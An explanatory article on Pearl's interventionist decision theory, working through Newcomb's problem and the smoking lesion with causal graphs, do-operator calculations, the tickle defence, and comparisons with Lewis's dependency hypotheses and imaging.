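# Pearl's interventionist decision theory on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

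## The two problems, and how conditioning differs from intervening

Interventionist decision theory is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's options by what would follow if something outside the situation set the act. Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek proposed it in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted it in his book *Causality* (2000). It is one version of causal decision theory (CDT), the family of rules that judge an act only by what it can bring about. The main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), also counts an act's being a sign of something good in its favour.

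The two theories agree on most everyday choices. Studying makes a student more likely to pass and is also good evidence that she will, so either theory can justify studying. Philosophers therefore argue over invented cases in which an act is strong evidence for something it cannot affect. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have become standard examples.

### The two problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the closed box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The agent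 knows all of this, including that nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

| | Million in closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the puzzle in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), with an argument for each choice. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always find the million, while people who take both almost always find an empty box, so taking one has the higher expected payoff. The argument for taking both, which decision theorists call a dominance argument, is that the million is already either there or not, and taking both pays $1,000 more in either case. Of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest came from readers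 who cheated or rejected the set-up. Philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

The smoking lesion has a longer history and several sources. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that one gene might incline its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In his *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Robert Stalnaker (1980) imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who thought that kind of explanation was as likely as the ordinary one, that smoking causes cancer. Nozick described a similar case, in which a man may have inherited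 a fatal gene that also produces scholarly inclinations. The man prefers academic life but takes up professional baseball, because choosing baseball would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

In the version of the smoking lesion now in use, smoking is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits this version to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Smokers get cancer more often, but only because a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. The agent enjoys smoking but would very much hate to have cancer, and she must decide whether to smoke without being able to find out whether she has the lesion. Because smoking is so harmful in reality, Everitt and colleagues replace the story with one about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Some treatments relax the assumption that smoking is harmless. For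 example, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) lets smoking cause cancer in some agents. The calculations below assume that smoking is harmless for everyone.

The two puzzles have a very similar structure. In each, a background fact determines whether the agent gets what she cares about most, her act is correlated with that fact but does not influence it, and she can take a small sure gain (the extra $1,000, the pleasure of smoking). Many people are nevertheless inclined to take one box in the first and to smoke in the second.

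### Conditional expected utility

Under both theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest average utility. A utility is a number she assigns to a possible outcome, and the average weights each utility by her credence in that outcome, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability. The theories differ in which credence they use.

EDT uses the credence in the outcome given that she performs the act. The resulting average is the act's conditional expected utility:

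V(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The vertical bar means "given". Conditioning on an act means discarding every possibility in which the agent does something else, then rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built his theory of preference on this quantity in 1965. In his later chapter *Decision*, it appears as the "desirability" of making a proposition true, and it applies equally to things nobody chooses, such as a sunny day tomorrow. Part of its appeal is that one formula covers both acts and weather without needing a notion of cause.

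Conditional probability, however, reflects every kind of correlation. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to show the kind of correlation that CDT's defenders want to exclude from decisions. They agree that the correlation is real and that an onlooker should use it, but they deny that it gives the agent a reason to act.

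CDT needs some other probability to put in the formula, and its defenders have offered several. In his letter to David Lewis, Stalnaker proposed the probability that a certain outcome *would* come about if the agent were to act. Lewis later included the causal facts in the states of the world that the agent averages over. Interventionist decision theory calculates the probability from a causal diagram.

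### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. In the lesion case, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and from the lesion to cancer, but no arrow joins smoking and cancer. The lesion is a common cause, meaning that it influences both variables and so makes them correlated even though neither affects the other. Statisticians call this confounding.

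Besides the arrows, a graph carries numbers. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, and multiplying these together yields the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values. For the lesion:

P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, treats every factor in such a product as a separate mechanism, which one could in principle alter while leaving the others alone. An intervention on X lifts X out of the mechanism that normally produces it and fixes its value by hand. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into X. In the joint distribution, it deletes the factor for X and puts the chosen value x wherever X appears in the remaining factors. Pearl wrote this as set(x) in 1995; the notation that stuck is do(x). For the lesion case, intervening to make somebody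 smoke leaves

P(lesion, cancer | do(smoke)) = P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

The middle factor, P(smoking | lesion), has gone, and with it the only route by which smoking carried information about the lesion.

Everitt and colleagues put the two decision rules side by side in a form that makes the disagreement easy to see. Let s be a hidden state, such as having the lesion, that the act does not influence. Then

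P(outcome | act) = sum over s of P(outcome | s, act) × P(s | act)

P(outcome | do(act)) = sum over s of P(outcome | s, act) × P(s)

The two formulas differ only in their last term, the credence in the hidden state. Conditioning updates that credence on the act, while intervening leaves it unchanged. If the act is no evidence about the hidden state, the last terms also match and the two rules give the same advice, which is why the puzzles need a common cause or something that behaves like one.

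### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Before we can calculate anything, we need to explain why the predictor is so accurate. We assume that each agent has a disposition to one-box or to two-box, and that this disposition fixes the act. The predictor inspects the disposition beforehand, perhaps with a brain scan, and the prediction matches it 99% of the time. The agent does not know which disposition she has and gives each a credence of 0.5. In the graph, arrows run from disposition to act, from disposition to prediction, and from prediction to the contents of the closed box. The contents and the act together determine the payoff. For simplicity, we assume that utility equals dollars.

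If we condition on her taking one box, she must have the one-boxing disposition, so the probability that the million is there is 0.99. If we condition on her taking both boxes, the probability is 0.01.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a large margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares, who also assume 99% accuracy, give $999,000 for the first figure, which looks like a slip.) The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the prediction is right with probability r, one-boxing has a conditional expected utility of $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing has $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. One-boxing has the higher value when r exceeds 0.5005, a figure that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out.

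Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from disposition to act. The act is then no longer evidence about the disposition, so the probability of each disposition stays at 0.5. The probability of the million is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, whichever act the agent considers.

One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

So the interventionist takes both. Nobody should read much into the half-million figures, which come straight from the assumption that the agent starts out evenly split about her own disposition. The gap between them does not depend on it. Write p for the probability that the million is in the box:

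One box: $1,000,000 × p

Both boxes: $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of p. An agent who is nearly certain that the box is empty, with p at 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000, and one who is nearly certain that it is full, with p at 0.99, compares $990,000 with $991,000. This is the dominance argument again, but here it follows from the graph. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend would advise her to take both boxes whether the closed box was full or empty.

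Interventionists can accept that two-boxers usually do not get rich. Stalnaker already granted in his letter that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing. Once she knows what she has done, she conditions on it like anybody else and expects $11,000. But she denies that taking one box would have put more money in the boxes.

A strange side effect of the deletion in this model is that half the weight in the expected-utility sum falls on a kind of agent that the original distribution rules out. Because the disposition fixes the act, an agent with a two-boxing disposition who takes one box originally has probability zero. After the intervention do(one box), that combination has probability 0.5. The sum can still be calculated because its payoff is well defined.

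Conditioning also has trouble with acts of probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes has no conditional probabilities given one-boxing, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent with credences this extreme does whatever she was certain she would do. The do-operator doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so she can still calculate and compare the values of both options.

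### The smoking lesion in numbers

Here the common cause only tilts the act. Let 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke, against 20% of the rest. Cancer strikes 90% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +1 to the agent and cancer −100. The first two sets of figures divide the population like this:

| | Smokes | Abstains | Total |
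|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| No lesion | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Half of all smokers have the lesion (0.16 out of 0.32), but only about 5.9% of abstainers do (0.04 out of 0.68). Conditioning on the act therefore gives

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.059 × 0.9 + 0.941 × 0.01 = 0.062

The conditional expected utility of smoking is 1 − 45.5 = −44.5, and that of abstaining is −6.2. An agent who applies EDT directly therefore abstains, despite knowing that abstaining protects nobody.

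Under an intervention the agent's credence in the lesion stays at 0.2 for both acts:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

Smoking is now worth 1 − 18.8 = −17.8 and abstaining is worth −18.8, so she should smoke. Like the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, the advantage of 1 does not depend on the probability of the lesion.

These results depend on the direction of the arrows. If the table were the same but smoking caused the lesion, and the lesion then caused cancer, no arrow would run into smoking. An intervention would have nothing to delete, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) would be 0.455, and an agent following interventionist decision theory would abstain. EDT's figures are the same in both cases because conditioning uses only the joint distribution. An interventionist also needs a causal graph, which statistics on smokers and cancer do not by themselves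 supply.

Both calculations are correct given the graph. An insurer who learns that a stranger smokes should put the stranger's risk of cancer at 0.455, while a researcher who assigns people to smoke by drawing lots should expect cancer in 18.8% of them. An agent deciding whether to smoke fits neither case neatly. Her wish to smoke may well come from the lesion, as the stranger's does, yet from her point of view the choice is hers to make. Glymour and Meek trace the disagreement between the two camps to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. The probabilities don't determine whether a deliberate choice is an event the agent observes in herself or an intervention she makes.

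## The case for treating a choice as an intervention, and the evidentialist reply

### Acts and actions

Pearl holds that a choice is an intervention for the person making it. In section 4.1.1 of *Causality* he distinguishes an "act" from an "action". An act is behaviour seen from outside, as the product of the agent's beliefs, character and surroundings. Onlookers can predict it and, once they see it, infer something about its causes. An action is an option the agent is still considering. He says it cannot yet be evidence of anything, because she has not done it. Once she does it, it becomes an act. On this view Newcomb's problem arises because the one-boxer confuses the two, treating an option she is still considering as though she had already seen herself take it.

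In the lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl repeats a short verse from the book, according to which the evidence an act provides about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose it. His claim is about which model an agent should use while she deliberates, and he does not mean that choices have no causes. The slides describe free will as an illusion that needs a computational explanation, and one question Pearl says this explanation should answer is what the illusion is useful for.

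Pearl supports the claim with examples of conditioning gone wrong. If people chose by conditional probability, as Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, puts it, patients would stay away from the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Doctors would also prescribe a drug to patients of known gender but withhold it from the rest, or the reverse. The slides have figures for a case of this kind. Of 40 men, 30 took a drug and 60% of those recovered, against 70% of the men who went without. Of 40 women, 10 took it and 20% recovered, against 30% of the others. The drug does worse in both groups, yet 50% of all treated patients recovered and only 40% of the untreated, because most of the treated were men and men recover more often anyway. A doctor who conditions on treatment will therefore give the drug to a patient whose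 gender she does not know, although she would refuse it to any man and any woman. Intervening leaves the proportion of men at one half:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

### Glymour and Meek's intervention variable

Glymour and Meek are more conciliatory. They think both camps can follow the rule that an agent should maximise conditional expected utility. As Reuben Stern explains in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent who follows this rule gets CDT's advice if she represents herself as intervening and EDT's advice if she does not. In a passage that Stern quotes, Glymour and Meek write that the disagreement "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". In their view, the camps disagree about whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides, which is a question about causes.

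For this to work, an intervention must be an event that an agent can condition on. The causal graph therefore needs an extra variable, with an arrow running from it into the act. In Newcomb's problem this variable has three values. One makes the agent take one box, another makes her take both, and the third, "off", leaves the act to its usual causes. The variable must be able to fix the act by itself, and it must be independent of the act's other causes. Drawing lots to decide who smokes is an intervention in this sense, because the lots determine who smokes and are independent of who has the lesion.

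The intervention is then independent of the prediction by the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom that connects causal graphs with probabilities. The condition states that, given the values of its parents, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not influence. The intervention variable has no parents in the graph, so it is unconditionally independent of everything it does not influence. It influences the act and the payoff, but not the disposition, the prediction or the contents of the closed box.

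The same result is visible in the path that joins the intervention to the prediction:

intervention → act ← disposition → prediction

Two arrows meet head-on at the act. Two causes of one effect are not evidence about each other until somebody learns about the effect. An agent who conditions on an intervention to take one box does learn that she takes one box, of course, but the intervention fully accounts for that, so the act gives her no further information about her disposition. Her credence in the million stays where it was. The lesion case works in the same way, with the lesion in place of the disposition. (All this assumes that she is certain of the causal model and has no evidence about anything her choice influences.)

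Glymour and Meek do not say which belief about deciding is correct. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reads them as advising people to find out whether they can intervene and then calculate accordingly. Pearl does take a side. Stern notes that Pearl calls his own rule "common-sensical decision theory" to avoid any hint that a noncausal theory could guide decisions.

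Some choices are clearly interventions. Stern imagines Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more often tired. But iron deficiency does not cause Moriah's plan to paint her face. She is intervening on her skin color, and it would be silly of her to leave the paint off for fear of fatigue.

### Can a predictable agent think she is intervening?

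Newcomb's agent is in a worse position than Moriah to regard herself as intervening. She would have to believe that the prediction is uncorrelated with her decision, but the predictor has an excellent record with people who faced the same choice and deliberated as she does. Stern concedes on the interventionist's behalf, in *The Chances of Choices*, that the agent has no reason to think she is an exception.

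In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent can be sure that her choice is not an intervention. Stern's thesis describes a predictor who is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. No outside influence could then set the agent's act independently of her disposition, because that would make some predictions wrong. The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent does not control the air pressure, so the possibility of error does not let her intervene. Conditioning on the act gives an expected payoff of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, and Stern thinks that EDT is right in such cases.

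An interventionist can reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibilities in which she is not intervening, however likely they are, and choose on the assumption that she is intervening. Stern develops this reply in *The Chances of Choices*, where he explores the idea that a choice is genuine only if each option has the same objective chance just before the agent chooses. This standard is very demanding because, as Stern acknowledges, upbringing, genes and personality dispose people towards some options all the time. He does not definitively endorse the view.

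His thesis contains what looks like a good argument against the reply. An agent facing the perfect predictor still doesn't know what she will do, and she has to rule out one of the two possibilities. It may already be settled which one, but there is also already a fact about what anybody will do in five minutes, and people deliberate about that without difficulty. Telling her that her choice doesn't count as a choice does little to help her decide.

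Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that the required interventions exist. A fallible predictor may go wrong because she misreads the agent's disposition, or because the disposition does not fully determine the act. If she errs only by misreading, as in the numerical example with the 99% accurate brain scan, then the disposition fixes the act and there is no outside influence on it, so there is no intervention to condition on. Yet the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, although almost nobody thinks they have a will that escapes causation.

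If the agent's disposition does not fully determine what she does, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles could account for the rest. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention, since they move her arm independently of her disposition, but she has no control over them. If she conditions on such an event, she is working out what to expect if a twitch makes her grab the second box, which is no basis for a decision.

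On Stern's account, an agent may represent herself as intervening only if the intention she forms by deliberating is among the outside causes of her act. This condition excludes twitches, but it raises again the question of whether her deliberation is independent of what the predictor saw.

Another answer to the missing intervention is to stop treating do(x) as an event. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, follows the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in holding that do(x) names an operation on the graph, so nobody conditions on it. One can delete an arrow from the graph even if nothing in the world could break the connection. The calculation that gave $501,000 for two boxes did this in a case where the agent's disposition fixed her act. This answer preserves Pearl's arithmetic but gives up Glymour and Meek's diagnosis. If do(x) is not an event, the interventionist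 is not maximising conditional expected utility, and the two camps disagree about a principle after all. Pearl then needs a reason why an agent should calculate with a graph she knows is wrong about her. His distinction between acts and actions is meant to give that reason, but an evidentialist can accept that deliberating feels different from observing and still ask why the agent should ignore the evidence.

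### How sure must a two-boxer be?

An agent might also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern first considers a simple average of the two calculations. If C is her credence that she is intervening, then

value of an act = C × (expected utility if she is intervening) + (1 − C) × (conditional expected utility)

With a 99% accurate predictor, the first calculation favours two boxes by $1,000 and the second favours one box by $979,000. Two-boxing comes out ahead only if

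C × $1,000 > (1 − C) × $979,000

which requires C to exceed 979/980. A credence of little more than 0.1% that she is *not* intervening is enough to make one-boxing better. Stern's own figure, for a 95% accurate predictor, is 899/900, which is nearly the same. The smoking lesion is more forgiving because the stakes are less lopsided: with the earlier numbers, she should smoke unless her credence that she is not intervening is above about 2.5%.

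It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in Newcomb's problem. In one of Stern's examples, ten of a hundred subjects have unknowingly received a free will that breaks the causal chain. The predictor is right about the other ninety and guesses correctly for half of the ten, which makes her 95% accurate. A subject who knows this should be 10% confident that she is intervening. By the simple average, she should take one box, because its expected payoff is $809,000 higher.

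Stern does not think the simple average is always right. Suppose Moriah also knows that children who are weirdly obsessed with Halloween tend to paint their skin and tend to be ostracised. She may suspect that such an obsession is behind her plan, so she isn't certain that she is intervening. The simple average then makes her count every correlation with yellowish skin, including the one with fatigue, though she knows her plan has nothing to do with iron. Stern proposes that she instead evaluate her *intention* to act and spread her credence over graphs of what might have caused it. The correlation with ostracism then counts to some extent, but the one with fatigue does not. This improves on the simple average but does little for the two-boxer, who worries that her intention comes from the disposition the predictor examined. She does better to insist that only genuine choices matter and refuse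 to average.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have a reply to the smoking lesion and to Pearl's examples. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a common cause can influence a deliberate act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that an agent can know what those are. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, the agent can notice the urge (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

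Suppose the urge strikes 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it, and that whether someone gives in to it depends on unrelated things. Whether or not she smokes, an agent who feels the urge should have a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, and so 0.455 that she will get cancer. With the same utilities as before, smoking has a conditional expected utility of 1 − 45.5 = −44.5 and abstaining has −45.5. Once she feels the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so smoking is also the better choice under EDT. As Vassend explains, the urge lies on the path between lesion and smoking in the graph, and conditioning on it blocks that path.

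Pearl's examples count against an evidentialist who copies population statistics into her own credences, but an evidentialist has no reason to do that. A patient already knows her symptoms when she wonders whether to see a doctor, and someone who moves a barometer's needle knows that the weather didn't move it. In *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, Caspar Oesterheld suggests asking people in a doctor's waiting room to bet on whether they are ill. If they would not accept the odds that the statistics imply for people who go to the doctor, the statistics never matched their conditional credences.

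The defence requires self-knowledge, which people often lack, and it assumes that the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that Eells excluded the possibility that the common cause changes the agent's decision rule. Others have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that introspection does not reliably break the correlation. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it does break the correlation in deliberative processes that follow from an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

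Eells thought that the same reasoning leads an evidentialist to take both boxes. But the prediction is harder to screen off from the agent's act than the lesion is. We can stipulate, as Stern does, that the predictor bases the forecast on both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow through with it. The agent's knowledge of her inclination then does not make her act irrelevant to the prediction. An evidentialist can therefore smoke and still take one box, because given what she knows, smoking is no evidence of the lesion, but taking one box is still evidence of what was predicted. Arif Ahmed, who gives a version of the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, takes this position.

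Huw Price reaches a similar pair of verdicts by another route. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, sides with causalists in realistic cases and recommends one box in the most "supernatural" ones, such as his version in which Satan fills the closed box. He starts with David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, who accepted that an agent who believes she has a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land may rationally bet on what it shows and ignore the known chance of heads. Price asks why evidence should override chance there but never override causation in Newcomb's problem. He proposes that causal beliefs should be constrained by the agent's evidence, so that Newcomb's problem involves strange causation rather than a conflict between causation and evidence. He expects both sides to call this a verbal trick. A two-boxer will certainly ask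 how renaming the connection could affect whether the money is already in the box.

### An argument without Newcomb's problem

Since each side can explain away the other's favourite cases, Vassend looks for a difference in ordinary ones. His example is a computer that works well but sometimes freezes, whose owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. She should plainly leave it alone, because leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work and tinkering will make it less likely to work. Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both of these reasons.

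His formal model amounts to a machine with two switches that works when both are in the same position. The first switch is up or down with equal probability. The second normally copies it, and we can suppose that they match 90% of the time. The owner can force the second switch up, force it down, or go to the cinema. If she forces it, she breaks its connection with the first switch, and the machine works with probability 0.5. If she goes to the cinema, the connection remains and the machine works with probability 0.9. An interventionist can affirm both reasons, because the probability that the machine works when left alone does not depend on what the owner might do to it.

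For an evidentialist, the owner's overall credence that the machine will work must be an average of her credences given each option, weighted by her credence that she will take it. If her credence is 0.9 given that she leaves the machine alone and lower given either other option, the average is below 0.9 unless she is certain that she will leave it alone. Suppose she gives tinkering a credence of 0.4. Her overall credence is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and deciding to go to the cinema raises it to 0.9, which makes that decision good news about the machine. The tickle defence does not help, because it conditions on a common cause and there is none here. Vassend does not assume that agents actually have credences about their own choices, only that their other credences are consistent with some such assignment.

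The obvious reply is that EDT still recommends the cinema, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend grants that an evidentialist can reach the right verdict by giving up the first reason, but he sees a problem with this. The owner of a real computer may have no precise probabilities to compare, only the two reasons, and they are enough to settle the matter. An evidentialist could also keep two sets of credences, one for the undisturbed machine and another for the machine when she intervenes on it, but the natural explanation of the difference between them is causal. And if evidentialists may use any causal reasoning in forming their credences, they can reproduce every verdict of CDT, which leaves nothing to argue about. His objection is therefore to how EDT reaches its answer, and it will not trouble an evidentialist who thinks that a decision theory only has to identify the best act.

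## How the theory compares with Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists already had a way to ignore non-causal correlations before anyone brought causal graphs into the debate. In *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis (1981) granted that a decision theory without causes is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but he thought it gave bad advice. He put the agent's causal beliefs into the states of the world that she averages over.

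### Lewis's rule

Lewis called these states dependency hypotheses. Each is a maximally specific account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. As Stern explains, it covers the chances of everything outside her control and the difference that each act would make to the chances of the rest. The agent need not know which hypothesis is true. She works out the value of an act under each hypothesis K, then averages:

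U(act) = sum over K of C(K) × V(act, K)

Here C(K) is her credence in K, and V(act, K) is the conditional expected utility of the act given K. If she weighted each V(act, K) by C(K | act) instead of C(K), the sum would be the act's ordinary conditional expected utility, and she would be following EDT.

The choice of states matters. Stern imagines Iverson, who hates practising and divides the possibilities into "I play well" and "I play badly". Either way he would rather have skipped practice, so he concludes that he should skip it. He wrongly treats his performance as settled, when it depends on whether he practises. Dependency hypotheses avoid this mistake because each one specifies how practice affects his performance.

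Lewis also argued that an agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. If she could, a fuller hypothesis would describe how her acts make one or another of the simpler ones true. That fuller hypothesis would hold whatever she did, and it is the one she should have used.

### The adjustment formula

Pearl's calculation can take almost the same form. Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, start from what an intervention on X leaves alone. Let Z stand for the parents of X. The probability of each value of Z stays the same, because deleting the arrows into X does nothing to whatever produces Z. The probability of an outcome y given x and z also stays the same, because the outcome responds to X and Z in the same way however X came about. And with the arrows gone, X carries no information about Z. It follows that

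P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This is the adjustment formula, which has the same form as the earlier formula for a hidden state such as the lesion. To get an expected utility from it, multiply by the utility of each outcome and add up. Grouping the terms by z gives

sum over z of P(z) × [sum over y of P(y | x, z) × U(y)]

The bracketed term is the value of the act given z, so the formula is Lewis's with the act's parents in place of K.

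In the lesion example, the lesion is the only parent of smoking. The values below use the earlier figures, including a credence of 0.2 in the lesion. The last column shows the result if the agent updates that credence on her act.

| | Value if lesion | Value if no lesion | Weighted by C(K) | Weighted by C(K given act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −89 | 0 | −17.8 | −44.5 |
| Abstain | −90 | −1 | −18.8 | −6.2 |

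Lewis's rule and the do-operator therefore give identical values, and both favour smoking.

"Lesion" and "no lesion" are much less specific than Lewis's definition requires, but he allowed for coarser divisions. Gallow (2024) explains in *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* that Lewis called a set of states "rich" if adding the full dependency hypothesis to an act and a state never changes the value. The two lesion states are rich if every carrier has a 90% chance of cancer and no further causal facts change that chance. They would not be rich if some carriers were certain to get cancer and others were immune. The average would still be correct, though, provided that smoking gave a carrier no evidence about which group she was in.

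A statistician using the adjustment formula can also make a mistake like Iverson's. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug that affects recovery partly by changing patients' blood pressure. A statistician who averages over blood pressure measured after treatment gets the drug's effect wrong, because that blood pressure is a result of treatment, not one of its parents.

The two theories differ slightly in practice on Newcomb's problem. In the brain-scan version, the adjustment formula requires the probability of the million given that the agent takes both boxes *and* has a one-boxing disposition. This probability is undefined because that combination has probability zero. Pearl's agent must therefore use the graph, in which the box's contents depend only on the prediction. Lewis's agent can instead average over "full" and "empty". Because the scan is occasionally wrong, either state can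 occur with either act, so she gets the interventionist's figures without surgery on the graph.

### Similarity and imaging

The philosopher James Joyce objected that Lewis's hypotheses are so detailed that nobody could have credences in them, and Stern agrees. On Stern's reading, Lewis responded by letting a simpler statement, such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer", stand for all the full hypotheses that agree with it. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, this statement is true if, among the possible worlds where the speaker smokes, she gets cancer in the ones most similar to ours. In judging similarity, Lewis gave most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then to exactly matching as much of actual history as possible, then to avoiding small violations.

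Pearl objects that Lewis's account of counterfactuals rests on a "metaphysical" notion of similarity between possible worlds. People might judge similarity differently, which would make it hard to explain why they agree so well about causal claims. There are also far too many possible worlds for a brain to search through, yet people understand counterfactuals with ease. A causal model is compact enough to store, and it gives a procedure for computing what would have happened. Stern adds Ellery Eells's complaint that appealing to counterfactuals gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. A smoker who blames her genes thinks they are out of her control, and she can think this without having any view about the semantics of conditionals.

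These are good objections to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, but they count less against his decision rule. An agent can apply the rule as long as she has beliefs about what depends on what, wherever those beliefs come from.

The formal gap between the two approaches is also narrower than Pearl's complaint suggests. Imaging, an operation Lewis described in 1976, moves the probability of each world in which the agent abstains to the most similar world in which she smokes, whereas conditioning on smoking discards the worlds in which she abstains. In the lesion example, 4% of people have the lesion and abstain. Imaging adds their share to the 16% who have the lesion and smoke, which makes 20%, and adds the 64% who abstain without the lesion to the 16% who smoke without it, which makes 80%. The probability of the lesion stays at 0.2, as it does under an intervention.

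Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that this holds for every causal model without loops. Such a model has background variables that nothing in the model influences, and their values determine everything else. An intervention leaves the background values alone and recalculates the rest, so each possible world has exactly one successor. If that successor counts as the most similar world, intervening and imaging are the same operation. The model then determines the successor, as similarity does in Lewis's theory. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), Pearl uses imaging to extend his theory to disjunctive actions, such as setting X to *either* of two values, which Lewis's semantics already covers.

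Huber also shows that these probabilities are conditional probabilities, if the agent starts with some credence in worlds that break the model's equations. The agent conditions on a proposition that is true in exactly the worlds that could result from the intervention, which is stronger than the proposition that she smokes. Huber concludes that Glymour and Meek's version of CDT is a kind of EDT in which the agent takes account of all her evidence, normally including the fact that she brings about the act by herself. An evidentialist who doubts that the agent does so in Newcomb's problem will not be persuaded. The proof also takes the causal model as given.

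### When the agent is unsure of the causal model

Lewis's choice of weights matters when an agent is uncertain which causal model is correct, as real agents usually are. Stern gives an example with two weather forecasters. The first puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and the second puts both at 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. Somebody in New Orleans knows that one forecaster is right and considers each equally likely to be the one, so her credence in bad air is 0.6. Then she sees rain. Because the first forecaster gave rain a higher chance, her credence that he is right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her credence in bad air rises to about 0.67. She is right to update, although she is certain that the two events have no causal connection.

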